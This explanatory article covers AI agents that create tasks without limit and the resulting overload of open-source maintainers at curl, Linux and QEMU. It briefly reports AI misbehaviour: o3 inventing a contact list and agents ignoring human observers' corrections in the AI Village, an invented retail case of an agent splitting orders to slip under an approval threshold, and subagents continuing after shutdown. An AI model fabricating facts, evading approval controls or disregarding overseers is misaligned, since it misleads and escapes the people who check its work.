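# AI agents that generate tasks without limit while pursuing a narrow goal

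## How a narrow goal produces a growing number of tasks

An AI agent with one narrow goal, such as finding bugs in a program, can go on creating tasks until the people and systems handling them fall behind. Most of the evidence comes from software projects in 2025 and 2026, where agents read code, file reports and propose changes much faster than people can check their work.

Suppose a company gives an agent one instruction, to find bugs in an open-source library (free code that a few volunteers maintain). The agent reads a file, picks out a function that seems to mishandle long inputs, and files a report. A volunteer then has to check the report by trying to reproduce the failure, searching for earlier reports of the same fault, and judging how serious it is. If the bug is real, another volunteer writes a fix and a colleague reviews it. The fix is new code, so the agent scans it. The same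 mistake may also occur elsewhere in the library, which is a reason to scan everything again. One report has now led to five more tasks, three of which people had to do, and the agent has filed more reports in the meantime.

An agent, in this sense, is a language model running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the loop as three steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software around the model turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back. A program that makes a fixed series of calls to a model has no such loop, and they do not count it as an agent. The difference matters here because in a loop the number of steps depends on what the model outputs along the way, and the programmer may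 not know it in advance. (They add that "plan" describes a pattern of output and implies nothing about humanlike understanding.)

A narrow goal covers one step of a larger workflow and leaves out the cost to the other steps. Most people's jobs have narrow goals too, but such a goal becomes a problem when nobody else in the workflow can push back. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example from retail. One agent's goal is to keep products in stock, and another's is to limit the cash tied up in stock. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents do well on their own measures, while the company has to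 process many small orders and loses its bulk discounts.

In software work, a finding is a suspected bug or vulnerability, whether or not it proves real. Triage means checking whether a finding is real, new and serious, and deciding who should act on it. Maintainers are responsible for reviewing and accepting changes to a project, and a pull request is a proposed change that awaits their review. The backlog is all the tasks that have arrived but are not yet finished.

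### Three routes

In the simplest case, a single agent keeps adding to its own list of tasks. While working on a request, it notices something further to look into, adds that to the list, and does the same on the next pass. Pengo Workbench's *Agent Keeps Expanding the Task* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of AI failures, describes a simple request that turns into a plan the agent never completes. The entry gives no cases or counts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it sensibly counts added steps as a failure only when adding them has become the agent's normal way of working, and not when the agent adds one clearly necessary step.

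Agents can also create tasks for one another. In the Research feature built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel. Early versions made errors "like spawning 50 subagents for simple queries" and kept searching the web for sources that did not exist, according to a passage from Anthropic's account quoted by the software developer Willison. Anthropic addressed these errors mainly by rewriting the prompts.

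An agent's false output can create work for other agents, just as deliberate delegation can. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a chat. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked for it. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, all four agents spent more than eight hours each looking for the list, although human observers repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues also warn that when an operator shuts down a supervising agent, its subagents may carry on working unless the system passes the shutdown signal to them.

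Finally, an agent can create tasks outside its own system, when its output becomes work for people. This can happen within an organisation that runs its own agents. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation, meaning that agents act faster than their human reviewers can examine what they do. Maintainers of a public project are in a worse position, because they can refuse a report but cannot pause the agent that wrote it, and they often do not know who is running it. Maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl and of the Linux kernel have described this situation.

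Real cases usually combine these routes. For example, a looping agent finds bugs, a supervising agent starts twenty more like it, and the maintainers receive the output of all of them. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a limit on one may not restrain another. If the operator stops each agent after a hundred steps, every loop ends, but the maintainers still receive any reports the agents filed before stopping.

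### What "unbounded" can mean

People call such task generation unbounded, or endless, and they mean at least three different things by it.

A process is literally endless if it never stops by itself. In practice, few such runs last long, because the money runs out or an operator notices and stops them.

A process lacks a designed limit if nothing in the software guarantees that it will stop, though it may well do so. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a missing "effective bound" and counts a loop as defective if its ending depends on what the model outputs, even if the loop normally ends.

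Task generation can also have a limit and still be effectively unlimited for the people who receive the tasks. If an operator designs a scan to stop after 500 findings, a team that can check 10 a week will still need 50 weeks to check them all.

Much apparent disagreement about the subject comes from switching between these meanings. Someone who shows that modern agents generally stop has rebutted the claim that they run forever, but hasn't shown whether the maintainers can keep up. An iteration cap adds the missing limit, but may still allow far more output than anyone can review.

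### How tasks multiply

Whether a chain of tasks dies out depends mainly on one number, the spawn rate, which is the average number of new tasks that one completed task creates. Call it m. One starting task leads on average to m tasks in the next generation, to m² in the one after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

If each task creates an average of 0.8 follow-up tasks (m = 0.8), one task leads to a total of 5, including itself. The total rises to 20 at m = 0.95 and to 100 at m = 0.99. When m is close to 1, small differences in behaviour produce very large differences in workload. An agent that adds a follow-up task in 95 cases out of 100 may look much like one that does so in 80, but it generates four times the work.

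When each task creates an average of one or more new tasks (m ≥ 1), the expected total has no limit, though a single chain may still end early by chance. If the number of new tasks follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.5, about 42 percent of chains die out. The others keep growing until something outside the process stops them. A cap on the number of generations does this, but it has to be low, because at m = 2 a chain capped at five generations after the first task contains 63 tasks, and one capped at ten contains 2,047.

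The formula treats m as constant, but in practice it will drift. If nobody changes the code, a bug-hunting agent will probably find fewer real bugs in the long run, because a program contains a finite number of them, and this would lower m. However, fixes and new features keep adding code to search. The agent's findings are also only suspected bugs, so it can keep producing them after the real ones are gone, with no obvious limit.

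### How a backlog grows

The spawn rate describes the production of tasks. The team receiving them might be able to handle, for example, 10 reports a week on average. In the simplest standard model, reports arrive at random moments, the team handles them one at a time in order, and handling times vary randomly around their mean. If λ reports arrive each week and the team can handle μ, a report takes an average of 1 / (μ − λ) weeks from arrival to completion, as long as λ is smaller than μ. The mean backlog is that time multiplied by the arrival rate.

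| Reports arriving per week | Mean time to completion | Mean backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | no stable value | grows by about 104 a year |

An agent that increases the team's incoming reports by 10 percent, from 9 to 9.9, multiplies the delay by ten, even though the team works as fast as before and can still, on average, handle everything that arrives. A team with little spare capacity is therefore vulnerable to long delays even before it is overloaded.

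When 12 reports arrive each week, the backlog grows by 2 a week. After a year, about 104 reports are waiting, and a new one waits roughly ten weeks. If arrivals then fell to 9 a week, the backlog would shrink by only one report a week, and the team would need two more years to clear it.

Reports take longer to complete than the table suggests because agents tend to deliver them in bursts, since a single scan can yield many findings. If the same average of 9 reports a week arrives in batches of ten, the mean time to completion rises from 1 week to 5.5 weeks, because most reports in a batch have to wait behind others.

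The other is feedback, which connects the queue to the spawn rate. Suppose 8 new reports a week come in from outside, and each report the team handles leads to 0.2 further reports on average, because a fix prompts another scan. The total arriving is then 8 / (1 − 0.2), or 10 a week. That equals the team's full capacity, so the queue no longer settles at any level. A spawn rate of 0.2 is far below 1, and each outside report leads to only 1.25 reports in total, counting itself. So a chain of tasks that is sure to die out can still overwhelm the people who handle it.

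All this assumes that the team's capacity stays fixed. People under pressure do work faster, but partly by checking less. Reid and colleagues point to automation bias, in which reviewers come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the work, and to decision fatigue, in which repeated requests for approval lead people to approve by reflex. The measured μ then rises and the backlog looks healthier, but triage misses errors it was supposed to catch.

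### BabyAGI, AutoGPT and what came after

Agents that write their own task lists became widely known in spring 2023. AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal the user chose, appeared at the end of March. BabyAGI followed on 3 April and had about 100 lines of code, according to noze's *BabyAGI*, a company's account of the period. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, was an investor and not a professional programmer. He told Fortune (2023) that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and wondered whether he could automate the whole founder. He realised only after a friend had named the prototype that it would work better as a general agent for carrying out tasks.

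BabyAGI is small enough to follow step by step. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reimplements it with LangChain's widely used library for language-model programs, and gives the code and the log of a run. The user supplies an objective, and the list starts with a single task, "Make a todo list". The program then repeats one cycle. It takes the first task off the list, sends it to the model with the objective and the names of some related earlier tasks, and stores the result. It then calls the model again with the objective, the result, the task it just finished and the tasks still waiting, and asks for new tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones. It ends the cycle by calling the model once more to put the list in order.

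Nearly everything about the task-creation step makes the list grow. The program prompts the model for new tasks after every completed one but never has it check whether the objective has been met. The prompt rules out overlap only with unfinished tasks, so nothing in it prevents the model from proposing a task that it finished ten cycles ago. The code turns every non-blank line of the answer into a task, so a reply of "No further tasks are needed" would add one more item to the list. The ordering prompt contains the instruction "Do not remove any tasks". Even an empty list does not end the program, which keeps looping with nothing to do. The only designed exit is an optional cap on the number of cycles, without which the program "will keep on going forever", according to a comment in the guide. When LangChain later packaged BabyAGI as a ready-made component, the cap was still off by default.

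In the guide's sample run, the objective is to write a weather report for San Francisco, with a cap of three cycles. The list of waiting tasks grows from 1 to 5 to 9. The log shows the effect of completing two tasks, each of which produced five new ones, a spawn rate of 5. At that rate, a hundred completed tasks would leave 401 waiting. The new tasks include researching historical weather patterns and comparing the forecast with the historical average, which are reasonable but unnecessary for a weather report. The task of writing the report moved from third in the list after the first cycle to eighth after the second, and the run reached its cap without producing a report.

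This was one demonstration with an early model, and the guide itself describes an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks" (the model had no access to weather data and made up its temperatures). The demonstration provides little evidence of how a 2026 model would behave in the same loop, but it does show how a program can follow each of its prompts and still get further from its objective with every cycle.

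Later designs changed the task-creation step. Nakajima's own BabyCatAGI creates its tasks once, at the start, and then works through them, according to the listing at E2B, a company that provides computing environments for agents. In the formula above, the first task has several offspring and the others have none, so the total is fixed once the plan exists. Such an agent cannot add a step when the work turns out to need one. Nakajima later archived the original planner and replaced it with a framework in which an agent writes and stores small functions. The project's description, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, includes a feature that invents tasks for the agent to practise on, with the number set by the user. It also contains a warning that functions which start other functions automatically can cause "unintended recursive executions", so the hazard had moved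 from task creation to the way functions trigger each other.

Larger systems, by contrast, kept creating tasks throughout, but gave this job to separate agents. Lin, for example, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* on weeks of experiments at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Hundreds of agents worked on a single project at the same time and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in a note of the same title, describes the structure Cursor arrived at: planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. ZenML, which makes tools for machine-learning engineers, adds that the workers do not coordinate with each other or consider the wider project. Each works on its task until it is done, then hands in the changes. If the judge decides to continue, the next cycle starts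 afresh, which is meant to keep the agents from straying from the goal. Gas Town, the programmer Steve Yegge's system for running many coding agents at once, has a similar design.

Cursor's design has an important addition that BabyAGI lacked, a judge agent that can decide in each cycle that the work is finished. Cursor's planners can also generate many more tasks than BabyAGI's single prompt, because sub-planners let planning capacity grow with the project. Whether the total number of tasks stays reasonable therefore depends a good deal on the judge, which may stop the work too early or let it run too long. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor's researchers found that agents could mostly keep a large project moving for days without losing track of it. That claim is about coordination, and it comes from the company that built the system. Anyone who intends to rely on the million lines of code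 would also have a great deal to review.

### Four views of the cause

Writers disagree about what causes the overload. Many maintainers say the bug finders are pushing work onto others, since a report takes almost no effort to produce and much more to check. Others answer that the findings are mostly real and worth having, and that there isn't enough capacity to fix what the agents find. Researchers who examine the code of agent systems see an engineering fault in loops and delegations that have no effective limit. Another view, from work on AI alignment, is that the goal itself is at fault, because "find bugs" doesn't specify when the work would be complete.

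## The view that finders push the cost of checking onto others

Maintainers who hold this view argue that a false report burdens the people who check it more than the person who sends it. Sending one costs little more than running a model, while a project's volunteers may need hours to find out that it is false. Economists call this burden an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. Volunteers also did the checking in the past, but writing a plausible report used to take skill and time, which limited the number of reports without any rule.

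Daniel Stenberg has kept an unusually detailed public record of the problem. He founded curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, and still leads its development after almost thirty years. He estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Nearly all the figures on curl's reports come from his own posts, and he is hardly a neutral source. However, the project's policy is to publish the reports it receives, including false ones, so outsiders can check many of his judgements.

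According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's security team had seven members in July 2025, and each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Stenberg works on curl full time and could absorb three wasted hours. Some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for the whole project, so one bad report could use up their time for the week.

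### The curl record

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. About 20 percent were what Stenberg calls AI slop: reports that a model had made up and the sender had not checked. About 5 percent described real vulnerabilities. The other three quarters fit neither group, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who wrote them.

curl was paying for such reports at the time. Since 2019 it had run a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for valid security reports, through HackerOne, a company whose platform handles reports for many organisations. The volume grew in the second half of the year. In one December week HackerOne delivered twelve reports and the team confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025, although good reports arrived by other routes in the same week. His email of 16 January 2026 describes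 seven more within sixteen hours. Some of those were real bugs, and the team spent a good while on them before concluding that none was a vulnerability.

Ten days later, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg explained his decision to stop paying. The programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and he considered it a success until the second half of 2024. He blamed its decline on slop, on worse work by human reporters, and on people who argued at length that their findings were critical but would not help fix them. The bounty ended on 31 January. curl also left HackerOne and asked reporters to use GitHub, which hosts its code.

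The move to GitHub lasted a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls it a mistake. GitHub's system gave the team no way to publish rejected reports or to discuss a report without the reporter seeing. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg noted that the inflow of reports had fallen substantially by then.

It soon recovered, but the reports had changed. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described submissions arriving at about double the 2025 rate, with almost no slop. Nearly every reporter now used AI, and most of the reports were detailed and accurate. By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. They also came in bursts. On one Thursday that month, according to his email of 18 May 2026, 18 reports arrived within 24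 hours, as many as curl used to receive in two months. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them and thought he might soon have to work less for his health.

His forecasts for the year were too low. In April he thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in an email on 5 June he raised the estimate to about 60. By November the project had confirmed 81, compared with the 87 that the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The team rated almost all of the new ones low or medium in severity. A more serious one, which it fixed in October, was a memory error that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

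### What share of the reports is valid?

Figures for the share of valid reports at curl range from under 5 percent to over 90 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| Batch | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before 2025 | a little over 15% | no figure |
| Reports in 2025 | under 5% | no figure |
| Reports in 2026 | 15–16% (as of April) | about 43% |
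| OSS Scanner batch, November 2026 | 11% (5 of 45) | 80% (36 of 45) |

The share of reports that describe vulnerabilities therefore fell to a third of its old level in 2025 and recovered in 2026. When Stenberg calls the recent reports mostly good, he means that they are accurate enough to be worth reading, though about five in six do not describe vulnerabilities. Nearly 60 percent seem to identify a real problem of some kind, based on adding the two figures for 2026, which cover slightly different months. The rest include reports of behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

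The last row concerns OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. curl had asked to join, and in November it received an email reporting 45 of them. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged that all but four of the findings identified a real problem. That makes 91 percent valid in the broad sense, but only 11 percent were valid in the narrow sense. The 11 percent isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, because curl had raised its threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Reviews with other tools show a similar gap. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues, of which curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability as of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026. A scan with Anthropic's Mythos model labelled five findings as confirmed vulnerabilities,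 and curl agreed with one.

Another 15 percent figure comes from autumn 2025, when curl worked through 809 possible issues from two AI scanning tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg wrote in an email on 17 October 2025 that about 15 percent were real problems, a category that includes ordinary bugs. The issues were raw tool output rather than reports somebody had chosen to send, so the figure is weak evidence of how many vulnerability reports were valid that year.

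For estimating the maintainers' workload, the broad share is the more useful one, because an ordinary bug needs a fix too.

### Why better reports can mean more work

Suppose a project receives 20 reports a week and needs 3 hours to check each one, which is towards the low end of Stenberg's range. Checking takes 60 hours a week, however many of the reports are valid. If 5 percent are valid, the project finds one real bug a week. If half are valid, it finds ten, and the checking time per real bug falls from 60 hours to 6. But the project then has ten bugs to fix each week instead of one. If each fix takes 5 hours (an assumed figure), its total work rises from 65 hours a week to 110.

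More generally, with N reports a week, c hours to check each one, a valid share v, and f hours per fix:

weekly work = N × (c + v × f)

hours per real bug = c / v + f

Raising the share of valid reports lowers the hours spent per real bug but increases the total weekly work. In the example, the number of reports would have to fall from 20 to about 12 a week to keep the total at 65 hours. At curl, the number of reports instead doubled while the share that were vulnerabilities roughly tripled, which implies about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities a week.

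A confirmed vulnerability also takes more work than an ordinary fix. Stenberg lists writing the patch, finding out when the fault entered the code, writing a detailed public advisory, and discussing all of this with the reporter and the team. Publication then leads to more reports, which is the feedback in the earlier queue calculation. As soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and fixes, he says, many researchers give them to their models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere or gaps in the fixes.

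However, better reports weaken the original complaint. The finder of a real bug did not create it, and an attacker with the same tools might have found it first. Stenberg accepts this. People often tell him to ignore anything involving AI, and he answers that ignoring a real vulnerability because of how it was found does not make users safer. Some of the team also sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to keep it secure.

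Finders do control how much of the work they do before sending a report, and how quickly they send the next one. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg says that a project may have an almost unlimited number of researchers looking for faults and only a few maintainers to deal with them. If a reporter leaves out a reproducer (a script that triggers the fault), the maintainers have to write it, because they need one for their tests. He advises anyone with several findings to ask how the project wants to receive them, and perhaps to send them slowly.

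The complaint that finders push work onto others also largely holds for findings that are correct but don't matter. Stenberg describes a growing number of reports in which an AI tool has combined curl's options in a sequence that no real program is likely to use. The faults exist, but fixing them protects almost nobody. curl's options allow an almost infinite number of such combinations, so these reports are unlikely to run out soon. If the project then publishes a vulnerability, security teams all over the world have to decide whether to update. Stenberg counts this as a reason to publish fewer of the trivial ones, so he applies the complaint to his own project as well.

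Refusing a request also takes work. In February 2026 a reporter challenged curl's refusal to list a bug in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities. The bug affected host names beginning with a dot, which the internet's ordinary naming system does not allow, and curl had fixed it in December. MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes, asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June before deciding in curl's favour.

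### Linux, QEMU and other projects

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, has complained mainly about duplicate reports. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, he was calling the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools. If four people each report the same five bugs, the project has to check 20 accurate reports to find five bugs, so three quarters of the checking is wasted. The senders can't easily prevent this because the list is private and outsiders can't see what has already been reported. Torvalds asked them to add something to the AI tool's output, such as a patch, and not to send reports they didn't understand.

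Bug reports for QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, rose sharply around March, the month curl's reports changed, according to *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026). The project's graph understates the rise because it excludes bulk submissions from accounts that the project reported for spamming. One of these accounts filed 120 apparently valid issues within a few minutes. If each took 3 hours to check, one person would need nine 40-hour weeks to check them all.

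Bennée also says that checking has become harder. Bad reports used to be easy to recognise, but they are now more plausible, and the developers have had to debate how much time to spend on doubtful ones in case they miss a real fault. One report ran to nearly 4,000 words and came with its own test program. A developer could work out after a while that it described QEMU shutting down if somebody corrupts the data it receives when a virtual machine moves between computers. It was still hard to tell whether this was serious, and deciding would probably take a specialist. Such reports raise the hours needed to check each one in the formula above.

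It is less clear how widespread the problem is. In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark. He calls the poll unscientific, and people with a problem are more likely to answer. But in HackerOne's figures for the four quarters before January 2026, curl's report volume rose sharply, while other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Rails and the JavaScript platform Node.js, saw flat or slightly falling numbers. Ruby was among the projects that reported the trend in April, so the rise may have reached it later.

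The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers about pull requests. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated that about one in four changes were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers named burnout as their main worry. Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they have more reviewers.

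The survey is better evidence of how maintainers feel than of what is in their queues. Its shares are people's own estimates, and the category combines two different things, since an AI-generated change may be a good one. The survey had 234 respondents, so the results for large projects must rest on a smaller group. It does not directly cover security reports. Contributors described their own habits much more favourably, and six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Both accounts could be true if a careless minority sends a large share of the changes.

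Machines can do more of the checking for pull requests than for security reports. Stenberg said in January that curl had no trouble with AI-generated pull requests, because about 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change, and no human needs to look at it until those jobs pass. There is no comparable test for a claim that some behaviour is dangerous, so a maintainer has to read it.

### Rules for accepting reports

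Projects have responded with rules about what they will accept, from whom and in what form. Most are meant to shift part of the burden back to the sender, and few have been properly tested.

#### Ending rewards

curl hoped that ending its bounty would remove the reason to send in made-up reports. Reports did become scarcer in February, but curl had moved to GitHub at the same moment, so the effect of the money is impossible to separate from that of the move. From March the volume climbed above its old level with no reward on offer. The improvement in quality probably had little to do with the decision either. When somebody asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts there as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The flat numbers at Ruby, Rails and Node.js point the same way, since those projects went on paying without a flood.

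He had partly expected this. In 2025 he noted that many senders of bad reports seemed to believe they were helping, and such people would keep sending them without payment.

Charging for reports would be a more direct remedy for an externality. Several people suggested a small fee, which the project could refund for a proper report. Stenberg expected a fee to reduce the number of reports but decided against it, at least for now. International payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would also deter some people with real findings.

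#### Requiring a proof of concept

GitHub, which also receives reports about its own products, now requires reports to include a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. Its engineer Jarom Brown said that his team was receiving many reports of theoretical attacks that turned out not to work when examined. An invented vulnerability is hard to demonstrate, so the rule should remove most made-up reports.

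The rule does much less against trivial findings. The 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, and curl still judged only five of them to be vulnerabilities. The rule is also easier for senders to meet than it used to be. Building a demonstration was once a difficult part of a reporter's job, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. The rule does save maintainers time, since they can run a script before they read a long argument. As far as is known, GitHub has published no figures on the effect.

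#### Asking for a patch

Torvalds, Bennée and Stenberg all ask reporters to propose a fix. A patch is often a clearer explanation of a problem than pages of description, and Bennée adds that if the fix needs a massive redesign, the model's analysis of the code may be wrong. Stenberg considers a patch useful even if it is only 80 percent complete.

curl's experience with OSS Scanner suggests that this helps only somewhat. Many of its findings included patches, and a few were almost exactly right. More often people had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the episode. In one case the tool had understood the matter backwards, and its patch would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. Somebody must therefore review a proposed fix with care, and that again falls to the maintainers.

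#### Reputation and newcomers

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, and GitHub warns that it will close reports in excluded categories this way. The penalty matters to people with a reputation to protect, but Stenberg found it nearly useless against others because they can open a new account the next week. A ban doesn't stop them for the same reason.

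A stricter approach would treat unknown senders differently from the start. Stenberg's list of what curl wanted from a reporting system included rate limits and a minimum account age. A project could go further and automatically close reports from newcomers. Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, so this would turn away many of the valid findings unless established contributors were willing to vouch for strangers.

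#### Handling reports in the open

Since 26 October 2026, curl has required reporters to file vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public issues, keeping only more serious ones private. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below the threshold for private treatment. The rule also covers bugs that people find without AI, but this makes little difference in practice because every recent report involved AI to some extent. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and write the fixes, and that more people will look for related mistakes before a release. Finders can also see what others have already reported, which should reduce the kind of duplicates Torvalds described. However, attackers can read about a fault before most users have the fix.

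QEMU took a smaller step in June, when it moved security reports from an email address to its ordinary bug tracker. One volunteer had been looking after the address, and this became unsustainable. Reporters now mark the issue as confidential in the tracker, so that more project members can see it and share the triage. This has spread the work, but nearly half of the confidential issues still open in September concerned parts of the code with too few maintainers, where, Bennée says, nobody is likely to look at them even after triage.

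The evidence on curl's rule is only a few weeks old. The team entered the 45 OSS Scanner findings in the public tracker over several days, to soften the impact, and reached a first verdict on all of them fairly quickly. But Stenberg credits the curl maintainers with that work and does not report much outside help.

#### Closing the queue for a month

curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. This went further than a work-in-progress limit, which would have reopened the queue as soon as the team had caught up. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One report reached his private email, and he ignored it. The maintainers rested, and they also returned to reviewing features that they had neglected for months. No emergency came up during the pause. Whether attackers gained anything was impossible to know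 so soon, and some of the reports had probably just waited until August. On other security teams that Stenberg belongs to, the flood continued through the summer.

### The risk of losing skilled researchers

Strict rules and long queues may also drive away the people whose reports a project most wants. Shubham Shah, a security researcher and co-founder of Assetnote, says that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and act on them. He no longer expects to send original research to some programmes he has contributed to for a decade, because they treat him as if he had no track record. Some experienced researchers may move to invitation-only programmes.

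Shah objects mostly to the effects of the flood, and some rules might help him. A reputation threshold would put his reports ahead of a newcomer's, and a proof-of-concept requirement would be only a small burden if it shortened the queue. Ending rewards is harder to defend on these grounds, because it takes income away from skilled and careless reporters alike. Stenberg conceded in 2025 that ending them would put off some professionals. Yet Joshua Rogers, a well-known bug hunter who uses AI tools, thought ending curl's bounty was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

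Curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, so it did not run out of capable finders, but who they are may have changed. An Anthropic employee using the company's scanner found the serious memory error that curl fixed in October, and the Trail of Bits engineer was also doing work that someone other than curl paid for. Independent researchers who live on bounties have no such employer. If they have stopped looking at curl, the count of confirmed vulnerabilities leaves out whatever they might have found.

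## The view that the findings are useful and repair capacity is short

Companies that build bug-finding systems generally agree that maintainers are overloaded, but they blame a shortage of people to check and repair what the systems find. They argue that vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone reports them and that attackers will have similar tools, so searching less would leave the bugs in place for attackers to find. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its own search, Anthropic argues that security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

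Some of the people who receive the reports agree. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF, hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Its guidance, by maintainers and by engineers from Google and Microsoft, divides the work into four stages: scanning, triage, writing and releasing fixes, and installing them. They write that all the attention has gone to scanning, so projects are getting stuck at triage, and Kubernetes is starting to get stuck on fixes as well. They want companies to pay for triage and to free experts from other work, but they also tell finders not to automate the filing of reports, and to send only those they would personally spend time following up.

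### Would attackers find the same bugs?

The case for continuing to search depends on how often attackers would find the same bugs as the agents. If a bug would otherwise have stayed unknown for another twenty years, reporting it takes up maintainers' time and protects hardly anyone.

Different finders do find the same bugs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an automated search of the Linux kernel that OpenAI ran in October 2026. The search reproduced 1,700 of 2,300 candidate bugs and turned 948 into working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a desktop machine, at about $1,280 each. OpenAI promised to help with patches. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors fixed more than 100 bugs of the same type and publicly discussed about 300 more. A week later Hackaday quoted the developers of OpenSSH, the widely used remote-login program, who had seen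 a number of cases where another researcher independently found a bug after an AI tool had identified it.

As far as anyone knows, these other finders were not attackers. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers in 2026, only about 200 had been added by mid-November to the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, said that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing from year to year, even though far more were being published. This is some evidence against the more alarming versions of the argument, but the list omits attacks that nobody has noticed, and early repairs may be keeping the number down.

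Disclosing a bug is also risky because the published fix shows attackers where it was. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. Users who are slow to install a fix may therefore be in more danger after it is published than before. This makes the argument for more searching strongest for serious bugs that are cheap to find and quick to repair, and much weaker for hundreds of minor ones.

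### Project Glasswing's findings, stage by stage

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May this scan had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities of all severities. The counts below cover only the serious ones.

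| High or critical findings, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing. The 530 disclosed bugs include some that Anthropic sent out unchecked, based on the model's own rating, so not all of them are among the 1,094.

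Of the findings that people assessed, 90.6 percent were real, and 62.4 percent were both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic projects nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in total if the same rates apply to the other 4,450 findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a doubt from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so the high rate may apply only to the best candidates.

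Commentators often quote the totals for all severities instead. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6 percent. The rate for high and critical bugs alone was 14 percent, so maintainers seem to have fixed the serious ones first. No person had checked 1,129 of the reports before Anthropic sent them. Anthropic says it sends unchecked findings when maintainers ask for them.

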